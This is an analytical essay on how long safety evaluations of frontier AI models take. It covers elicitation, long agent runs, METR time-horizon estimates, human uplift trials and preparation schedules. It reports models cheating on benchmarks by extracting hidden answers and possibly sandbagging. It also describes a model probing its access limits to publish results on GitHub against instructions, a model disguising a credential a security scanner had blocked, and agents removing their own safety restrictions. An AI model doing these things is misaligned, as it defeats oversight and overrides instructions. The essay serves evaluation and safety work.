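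The audit looked for bad behaviour, but the loop has the same structure as elicitation. It found that the model reliably refused plain requests for instructions to make controlled drugs, but occasionally answered when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question.

Agents can also improve agent software. In *ReCreate* (2026), an agent that rewrote such software after studying records of earlier runs outperformed human-designed agents in 13 test settings. Some of these systems still involve people. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a person approves the first version of the software before the loop continues alone.

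An agent that tries to raise a score may find a way to raise it without doing the task. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns of this and that the agent may remove safety restrictions from its own software. It recommends keeping safeguards where the agent cannot edit them and reviewing the new code before use.

People must still decide whether a success is genuine. When METR looked for cheating by o3, it flagged unusually high-scoring runs in one set of tasks and had another model flag suspicious runs in a second set. Both methods produced a great many false alarms, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In the three groups of tasks where high-scoring runs had revealed cheating, METR examined every run by hand and found far more of it, because many attempts had failed and left the score low. Detection tools have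 probably improved since 2025, but a loop that repairs its own tests creates new opportunities to cheat.

Sorting the failures is harder to automate when the model might be underperforming on purpose. If the model under test diagnoses its own failures, it could label a deliberate one as a real limit. An older model has less reason to mislabel failures, but it may not recognise what the newer model could have done. Automation also works best where a computer can mark the result, as in coding and hacking. For biological advice, experts still have to judge whether an apparent improvement is real.

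Even so, the possible saving is large. Suppose agents cut the reading and repairs from two days to two hours, and ten times the computing power cuts the one-day run to 2.4 hours. Five cycles then take 22 hours instead of 15 days. If people spend half a day approving each round and two days checking the final result, the total is just under five and a half days. The saving is smaller when the model has to work on one task for a long time. If each run takes a day and more machines cannot shorten it, five cycles take at least five days, even if the reading and repairs are instant.

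## Tests of agents that work for days or weeks

In a long-horizon agent test, a model acts on its own through many steps over hours, days or longer. It might have to rebuild a program or break into a simulated network. The model needs the result of each action to choose the next one, so the steps of a single run can't be run in parallel.

A run of 20,000 steps at 15 seconds each takes about 3.5 days. Running a hundred copies of the model in parallel doesn't shorten this, because each copy does the whole job, but it does make the result more precise. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 20 percentage points with six runs and 5 with a hundred. If the evaluators correct a fault after each run and start again, four rounds take two weeks. The three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 would hardly have been enough for one run.

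The hundred copies also need a connection that can serve them all. If they shared one that handled only two requests at a time, and the model spent 10 of the 15 seconds in each step writing, the hundred runs would take almost four months.

A run gets shorter only if its steps get faster or fewer. With N steps, the duration is

T = N(g/f + e) + w

Here g is the time the model spends writing in each step, f is the factor by which faster chips or software speed up the writing, e is the time its tools take in each step, and w is the total time spent waiting for outside events. In the example, g is 10 seconds and e is 5 seconds. Writing five times as fast cuts the run from 3.5 days to 1.6, and even instant writing would leave 1.2 days of tool use. If the model also has to wait two days in total for replies from people or for new data, the run takes at least 3.2 days.

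Evaluators can simulate some of these waits by moving the computer's clock forward and sending an invented reply at once. This saves time but may give the model another clue that it is being tested. Evaluators can also save the state of a run at intervals. If the test software breaks at hour 60, they can repair it and resume from hour 59, unless the repair changes something the model relied on from the start, such as its instructions.

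### Task length and running time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The researchers measured task length by timing people with relevant expertise. The 50% horizon was around 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as o3.

These are minutes of human work, and a model may need far fewer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. At four times human speed, a model would finish a 16-hour task in four hours.

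METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could share them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems. Extra machines therefore do the least to shorten these tasks.

So far, the runs take up little of the calendar time in METR's evaluations. METR runs each task six times, and the roughly 1,000 runs take about a day in theory. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because staff also have to set up access, adjust the agent software, restart broken runs and check for cheating.

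Longer tasks would change this balance. At four times human speed, a model needs 10 hours to complete a task that takes a person a 40-hour working week, and about three weeks for one that takes a 2,000-hour working year. Those times assume the model succeeds. A failing model may keep running until it reaches its time limit, and evaluators need some tasks that it fails to tell where its ability ends.

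### Timing people on long tasks

People also have to do the long tasks, so that evaluators can label each task with the time it takes a human. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

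Measuring how long a person needs for a month-long task takes at least a month, although several people can attempt it in parallel, and evaluators can finish this work before the new model exists. They have timed few long tasks, however. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

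Uncertainty in the human times matters more to evaluators who want to know the time horizons themselves than to those who want to know how fast the horizons double. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

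METR's data are therefore good enough to show how fast models improve, but a release decision usually depends on whether one model has passed a fixed level. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress. Measuring how long people take on more of the long tasks would reduce the error.

### What METR's tasks can still measure

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to task length, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when the suite has many tasks shorter and longer than that. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

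The estimates had become very uncertain even before they reached that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended, and more runs of the same tasks would not have supplied it.

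Cheating made the next estimates worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
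|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting these runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

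METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was probably right, but an evaluator who relies on the trend will overlook a model that departs from it, which is the kind of model it is most important for a pre-release test to catch.

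METR has since published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The November 20 update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take a working year about 20 months later. Runs of three weeks would then become normal, unless models also get faster.

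The new suite also includes open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Such tasks resemble real research more closely than debugging does, but experts have to judge every result, which adds human work to a test that already takes a long time to run.

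The horizon depends heavily on the type of task. In April 2026, METR reported early results in which agents completed some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Yet Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam is a critic of those extrapolations, and real work is harder to score than a benchmark. Still, a long horizon on tasks that a computer can mark does not establish the same horizon on less tidy work.

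### Whether short runs predict long ones

Evaluators could avoid many long runs if short ones predicted their results. The simplest prediction assumes that a model fails at a constant rate, so that each further hour of the task carries the same risk. If h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A model with a horizon of two hours would then complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of 16-hour tasks. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord found that this rule fitted the data of Kwa and colleagues well. In 2026, he and another analyst, Fergus Hamilton, fitted a more flexible curve,

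S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ below 1, success declines more slowly on long tasks. Hamilton's values of κ for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.6, the same model would complete 9% of 16-hour tasks, more than 20 times as many as under the constant rate. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve does not support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model and the other half do not. It fails at a constant rate in both, but its horizon is eight hours on the first kind and 30 minutes on the second:

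| Task length | Success on suitable tasks | Success on unsuitable tasks | Average | Prediction from the two-hour average at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 25% | About 0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |

The average success rate declines slowly, which makes the model seem more reliable the longer it works, but its risk of failure does not fall during any task. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the suitable half of the tasks.

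Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations. If all two-hour tasks were equally difficult for the model, it would succeed in both of two runs 20% of the time (45% × 45%). In the mixed example, it does so 36% of the time, because it tends to succeed repeatedly on the tasks that suit it. METR's data look more like the mixed case. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

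The 36% is also the model's success rate on four-hour tasks, and this is no coincidence. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a two-hour task expose the model to as much risk as one run of a four-hour task. Zhao proves a general version. If S₂(t) is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, then

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The risk within each task is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The formula assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that the mix of suitable and unsuitable tasks is the same at every task length.

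Zhao estimated k from METR's public records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. Comparing runs launched at different times suggested a rising risk for all five leading models in METR's older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. The result did not hold for any of the ten leading models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks with measured human times. The evidence for a rising risk is therefore weak. A rising risk could also mean either that a model's mistakes build up during a task or that longer tasks are harder for models than their human times suggest.

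Separate evidence indicates that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

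To predict the average success rate on longer tasks, evaluators need to know only whether the curve keeps its shape, not why it flattens. The reason for the flattening matters when they are worried about one particular attack. If the tasks differ as much as in the mixed example, a model with a low average can still complete some long attacks reliably, and evaluators can't tell which ones from the average. They then have to run the attack itself, or something very similar, at full length.

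Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly at each of several lengths. Evaluators could stop a 40-hour task after one hour, four hours and so on, and compare the results. They could run most of these experiments on existing models before a new one arrives, but would still have to check that the pattern holds for the new model.

### Failures that appeared in long runs

Longer runs also give a model more time to do something its users never wanted. If a model broke a rule at random, on average once per 100 hours of work, a hundred one-hour tests would have a 63% chance of catching it, slightly higher than the chance for one 3.5-day run. Evaluators could then replace the long test with short ones run in parallel. But if a model breaks rules only after hours of failed attempts, no number of short tests will reveal it.

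OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes failures of this kind in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and it paused access to the model.

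In one case, the model working on a public benchmark had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on its outside access, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up at that step. A half-hour test would have ended before the failure, and a longer test of an earlier model would not have predicted it.

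In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI points out that each step of a long run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. A test that scores each action separately can therefore miss the problem, even if the run is long enough for the problem to occur. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so a model that obeys a rule in the first hour may not obey it on the third day.

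The length of the tests was probably only one reason they missed these failures. The GitHub case happened during an internal evaluation, so a long test with realistic tools can reveal such behaviour before a public release. But a three-day test in a sealed environment with no outside services would not have shown whether the model would publish its results. OpenAI says tests should match real use in both the kinds of work and the length of the runs.

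OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

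Such replays save time because evaluators can start close to the point where the failure began. But like replayed jailbreaks, they cover only failures that someone has already seen. They also do not always reproduce the original behaviour, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly.

OpenAI does not report how many hours of work it took to find these failures, or how often they occurred. The GitHub case took an hour, which fits into almost any access window. Evaluators have no comparable figure for failures that first appear after days of work, so they cannot yet say how long a test must run before a clean result is reassuring.

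## Building the tests before the model exists

Evaluators can do much of a test's slow work before the final model exists, which shortens the review if that work would otherwise be on the critical path.

Some steps need no model at all. Others need a model to practise on, and an older one or an early checkpoint will do:

| Kind of test | Needs no model | An earlier model or checkpoint will do | Needs the final model |
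|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions, expert scores, marking guide | Debugging, first prompts, checking the automatic grader | Scoring run, reading suspicious transcripts |
| Uplift trial | Threat model, tasks, ethics approval, recruitment | Pilots, training of participants | Participants' work with the model, scoring |
| Expert red-teaming | Vetting testers, defining a failure | Automated search, practice | Search of the final safeguards, retest after repairs |
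| Elicitation | Practice tasks and test tasks | Agent software, most spurious failures | Last cycles |
| Long-horizon agent test | Simulated environments, timed human attempts | Repairs to the test software, comparison runs | Full-length runs |

Every outside test also needs a contract and secure access, which can be slow to negotiate. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers publish. With a standing agreement, the two sides can settle that dispute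 once instead of during each review. Most evaluators still have weaker terms. SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Developers can also prepare answers to evaluators' questions. When METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Developers could probably draft many such answers during training. Doing so might have shortened METR's five-day wait with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

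Some preparation for a review takes longer than the review itself could. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. It completed an automated system for this in October, seven and a half months later, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company can now use the system on new filters from the first day.

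### A twelve-week project

Suppose an evaluation takes twelve weeks if the evaluators do everything in sequence:

| Step | Weeks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and tasks | 2 | No model |
| Contracts, ethics approval and recruitment | 3 | No model |
| Human baselines and scoring rules | 2 | No model |
| Debugging and first elicitation | 1.5 | An earlier checkpoint |
| Last elicitation and the tests themselves | 2.5 | The final model |
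| Analysis and judgement | 1 | Results from the final model |

If the evaluators start when the model arrives, the decision comes twelve weeks later. Seven of those weeks are spent on work that doesn't require the model, so finishing that work beforehand cuts the wait to five weeks. Practising on a checkpoint could reduce this to three and a half weeks, plus the time it takes to check that the practice still applies to the final model.

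Preparation has to start early enough, however. If it starts only four weeks ahead, three weeks of it remain when the model arrives, and the review takes eight weeks.

The larger gain comes from reusing the preparation. A team that repeats all twelve weeks for each model can assess about four models a year. If it reuses the same tasks, contracts and baselines for the next model, it can assess about ten, which is enough to keep up with a new leading model every seven weeks.

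### When results from a checkpoint carry over

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes how an imaginary developer could follow the EU's code of practice. The developer runs light, possibly automated tests at fixed points during development. For example, it tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, at the end of each phase of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model answers and acts), and just before more teams or new tools get access.

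Each doubling in the amount of training takes longer than the last. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, the doublings fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. Evaluators who receive the day-50 checkpoint have seven weeks to repair their software before the run ends, but they are practising on a model with half the final model's training.

Fixes to the test software nearly always carry over to the final model. If a checkpoint can do a dangerous task, the final model probably can too, so the developer has an early warning. A failure is harder to rely on, because the model may have learned the skill later in training.

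The example framework has a rule for a similar problem, in which a developer wants a lighter assessment for a new model because it resembles one that has already passed. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher on light capability tests, within a negligible margin of error.
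- The developer knows of no other change, for instance in the safeguards or the way people will use the model, that could materially raise the risk.

METR wrote these conditions for another purpose, but they would also work for a fully tested checkpoint and the final version. Evaluators would have to compare the two with the safeguards off, because otherwise a final version that had only learned to refuse, as GPT-4.5 did, would seem to have lost knowledge.

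The margin of error can also hide a difference between the two versions. With 350 questions and a standard error of 2.7 points for each version, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 3.8 points. The final model could score seven points higher without the difference being statistically significant. Asking both versions the same questions helps, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their results correlate at 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.1 points, and a gain of just over four points becomes significant.

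It is best to fix such a rule before anyone sees the final scores, while nobody knows which rule would allow the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Forecasting which tests will be needed

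Preparing every possible test would cost too much, so developers have to guess which dangers the next models will bring. The usual method is to extend a trend. If a model's time horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches a threshold H after

t = d × log₂(H/h)

If a model's time horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach a threshold of 40 hours in eight months. But if the 10-hour estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, as METR's older estimates could, reaching the threshold could take anywhere from about three to thirteen months. If a test takes seven weeks to prepare, that work should start within the next seven weeks, even though the most likely date for reaching the threshold is much later. Under METR's example framework, developers give this kind of range for each risk by stating the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile of when they expect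 their models to reach the next danger level, and they explain why.

Forecasts also determine the safety margin, which must cover the growth in ability until the next assessment. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. The margin runs out early if growth is faster than forecast. METR estimates that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At the new pace, a margin meant to cover six months at the old one would last just over three months.

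Forecasters have done better at naming the areas of danger than at predicting how fast or how far models would advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed areas for which the company was developing threat models and tests before they met its criteria for regular tracking. One was long-range autonomy, which caused trouble inside the company 15 months later. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic arranged METR's recent study of its research pace because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

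Numerical predictions have a poorer record. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's study found progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. The top of the forecast meets the bottom of METR's range, so the miss may be smaller than it looks. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, the experts overestimated the models. Because the errors go in both directions, developers cannot correct for them by always adding the same amount.

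Anthropic's first safety policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that a model that passed its tests would stay safe through further growth. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company admitted that tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. It also said that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026).

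A forecast can therefore justify starting work on a test, but it is a poor reason to skip one. If the danger comes later than expected, the developer has built the test earlier than necessary. If it comes sooner and no test is ready, the review has to include weeks of work that could have been done before the model existed.

### Human trials on a schedule of their own

Uplift trials benefit most from preparation, but they still require eight weeks with the model. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, therefore proposed separate trials about every six months, and more often later. Developers would still run the quick tests on every release and use the latest trial to judge what those scores mean for real users.

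The age of that guidance depends mostly on how long the analysis takes. If an eight-week trial starts with a brand-new model and the team publishes the result as soon as the trial ends, the guidance rests on a model that is two months old. The model is eight months old by the time the next trial replaces that guidance. The Active Site team needed another six months to publish, which would make the range eight to fourteen months. If models' horizons double every four months, they grow elevenfold in fourteen months.

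Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than expected from its benchmark scores, the developer can tighten the safeguards, which is impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download. He also excludes cases where the harm that could occur between two trials is intolerable. The developer also needs the stronger safeguards ready beforehand, since recent filters for chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to build.

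For periods when evidence is needed constantly, Righetti suggests a continuous trial, which enrols new participants as new models appear. Medicine has a precedent in the platform trial, in which researchers keep one protocol, one network of hospitals and one comparison group while adding or dropping treatments. REMAP-CAP, an international trial for severe pneumonia, was already enrolling patients before 2020 and had a plan for a pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, the researchers added treatments to the running trial instead of setting up a new one.

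A laboratory trial with AI could work the same way. Each week 20 people would start, ten with the newest model and ten with only the internet, and each would stay for eight weeks. The laboratory would then hold 160 people at a time, about as many as took part in the Active Site trial. Telling a success rate of 5% from one of 20% takes 73 people per group, or eight weekly intakes, and the last intake would finish 15 weeks after the model appeared. If a trial instead started every six months, the result for a model that appeared at a random time would take 21 weeks on average, 13 until the next start and eight for the trial itself, and 34 weeks at worst.

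The continuous trial is faster on average but needs over 1,000 participants a year, compared with about 300 for two separate trials. Sharing a comparison group would reduce the number needed, for example from 292 to 219 when testing two models at once. The comparison group has to work at the same time as the groups using the models, because search engines and online guides also change, so people who used the internet in January are a poor comparison for people who use a new model in June.

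### Risk reports that follow the calendar

Some developers and evaluators have begun to treat the whole assessment this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. Each report covers all its public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. That analysis can focus on what has changed, which should be quicker than starting from scratch.

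Longer intervals between rounds of testing allow better tests but require larger safety margins. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company once finished three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic also practised writing risk reports. In 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with an independent review by METR, to prepare for obligations it might face later.

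A periodic review can find problems that no test of a new model would reveal. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, Anthropic disclosed in the August 2026 report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The gap affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used another model to search all the exchanges and found no clearly malicious use, but raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

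METR tried a version that covers several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

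Outside reviews of periodic reports can come late. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report with extensive access to internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. The review is still useful for judging the company's methods, but it came too late to affect how Anthropic used the July models during those sixteen weeks.

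A lighter review was only a little faster. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone and published on October 20. Without outside reviewers, readers would have to take the company's word for most of the report's claims. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

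### How preparation fails

A test can become too easy before anyone has used it. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that the models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

To avoid this, evaluators have to write tasks well beyond what current models can do. If horizons double every four months and a test takes eight months to build, its tasks must be four times as long as current models can manage just to match the models available when it is finished. For the test to remain useful for another year, some tasks must be 32 times as long. If current models have a horizon of 10 hours, those tasks would take 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and people have to do them first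 if evaluators want measured human times.

New capabilities and tendencies can also fall outside the prepared tasks. OpenAI had singled out long-range autonomy in advance, but its pre-deployment tests still missed the GitHub case and similar failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Evaluators can reserve some days of the review for open-ended testing, as METR's example framework recommends, but this leaves less time for prepared tests.

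Late changes to the model can undo earlier work, much as METR lost a large part of its access period to a bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the twelve-week example, a change that invalidates the work on the earlier checkpoint lengthens the review from three and a half weeks back to five. If the change comes after the final tests have begun, testers must restart those too. Developers could prevent this by not changing the model during the review, but they must repair the safeguards when testers break them.

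Finally, the content of a test can leak into a model's training data, and the risk grows with the time between writing the test and using it. In 2023 OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, were in GPT-4's training data, and it left the collection out of its reported results. Deliberate efforts to exclude material can also fail. According to Clubic, Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 check part of the August risk report, and the model pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed several times for a collection of alignment research. Such research often describes tests in detail, so these failures can expose a model to their content.

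Evaluators can keep their questions secret, but contractors, human test-takers and earlier models have to see them during preparation. Evaluators can also wait to write some questions until the developer has stopped collecting training data. Those questions also need expert scores and a marking guide, so part of the seven weeks of early work moves closer to the model's arrival, and some of it may have to be done during the review.

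## The minimum review window that the slow work implies

Even with its tests prepared, a developer needs time to assess the finished model. How much time depends mostly on how much the model differs from the last one it assessed, and on whether the decision has to wait for a human trial. The schedules below cover three situations. A few of the durations come from published accounts and the rest are assumptions, so the totals are rough.

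### A minor update

Suppose a developer trains a released model a little further, for instance to improve how it follows instructions, without changing its safeguards. The evaluators already have working tests, access to the model and the old version's results.

| Step | Working days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access and a short trial run | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Automated tests | 3 | Reported (UK AISI: a few days) |
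| Reading transcripts, comparison with the old version | 1 | Assumed |
| Judgement | 0.5 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **5** | |

UK AISI needed one to two weeks for automated testing with quality assurance and reporting, so five days is at the fast end. That timeline is plausible for an update because the evaluators mainly have to explain where the new scores differ from the old ones.

The total depends most on the assumption that nothing breaks. Running the tests twice as fast would save a day and a half. A fault that spoils the results would add four days, three to repeat the tests and one to check them again, bringing the review to nine days.

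### A large gain in capability

Now suppose the new model is much better at hacking and at working alone. The evaluators have debugged their tests on an earlier checkpoint, but they don't know how to get the final version to perform at its best.

| Step | Working days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access and automated tests | 3 | Reported (UK AISI: a few days) |
| Elicitation, three cycles of three days | 9 | Assumed |
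| Long agent runs, one of 3.5 days and one repeat | 5 | Assumed (the runs continue over a weekend) |
| Analysis, checks for cheating, report | 4 | Derived (UK AISI's one to two weeks leave 2–7 days after the tests) |
| Judgement | 2 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **23** | |

The slow work takes about four and a half weeks. It would take four weeks with two cycles of elicitation and nearly six weeks with five cycles. The long runs come after elicitation because evaluators who start them earlier may have to repeat them with better software.

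OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra gives a rough check on the total. The first tests took a few days and another 25 calendar days (17 working days) followed, which makes about 20 working days, although OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards during that time.

Evaluators can search for ways around the safeguards while they test how dangerous the model is. Four rounds of search, repair and retest at five days each take 20 days, and the evaluators have 21 before the judgement begins. But this works only if the safeguards are ready on the first day, which is the most important assumption in the schedule for today's models. If the developer waits to see how dangerous the model is before preparing the safeguards for testing, the two sets of tests run one after the other and the review takes 43 working days, or almost nine weeks, not counting the time to build the safeguards. Even 20 days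 may be too few for the search, since the four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 searched for more than a month.

Future models could make the agent runs the slowest step. Allowing 3.5 days per run is more than enough at present, but a task that takes a person a working year would take a model about three weeks. Running such a task twice would take six weeks instead of one, and the whole review would take 48 working days.

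Automation could shorten the elicitation. If AI agents read the failures and repair the tests, as in the earlier example, five cycles take about five and a half days instead of 15. If the agents' repairs can be trusted, the review then takes less than four weeks, even with more elicitation than the table includes.

### A decision that needs a new human trial

Sometimes the quick tests cannot settle whether a model would help a beginner in a laboratory, and the developer decides to wait for a trial. If it has designed the tasks, obtained ethics approval and found volunteers in advance, the schedule looks like this:

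| Step | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment, safety training, random assignment | 1 | Assumed |
| Trial | 8 | Reported (Active Site) |
| Last scoring and main analysis | 2 | Assumed (Active Site took six months to publish) |
| Judgement | 1 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **12** | |

The other tests fit within the eight weeks of the trial and add nothing to the total.

A developer that has prepared nothing should expect to wait more than a year. The whole Active Site project took that long, so a team that needed only the main result might finish some months sooner, but preparation still affects the total time more than anything else.

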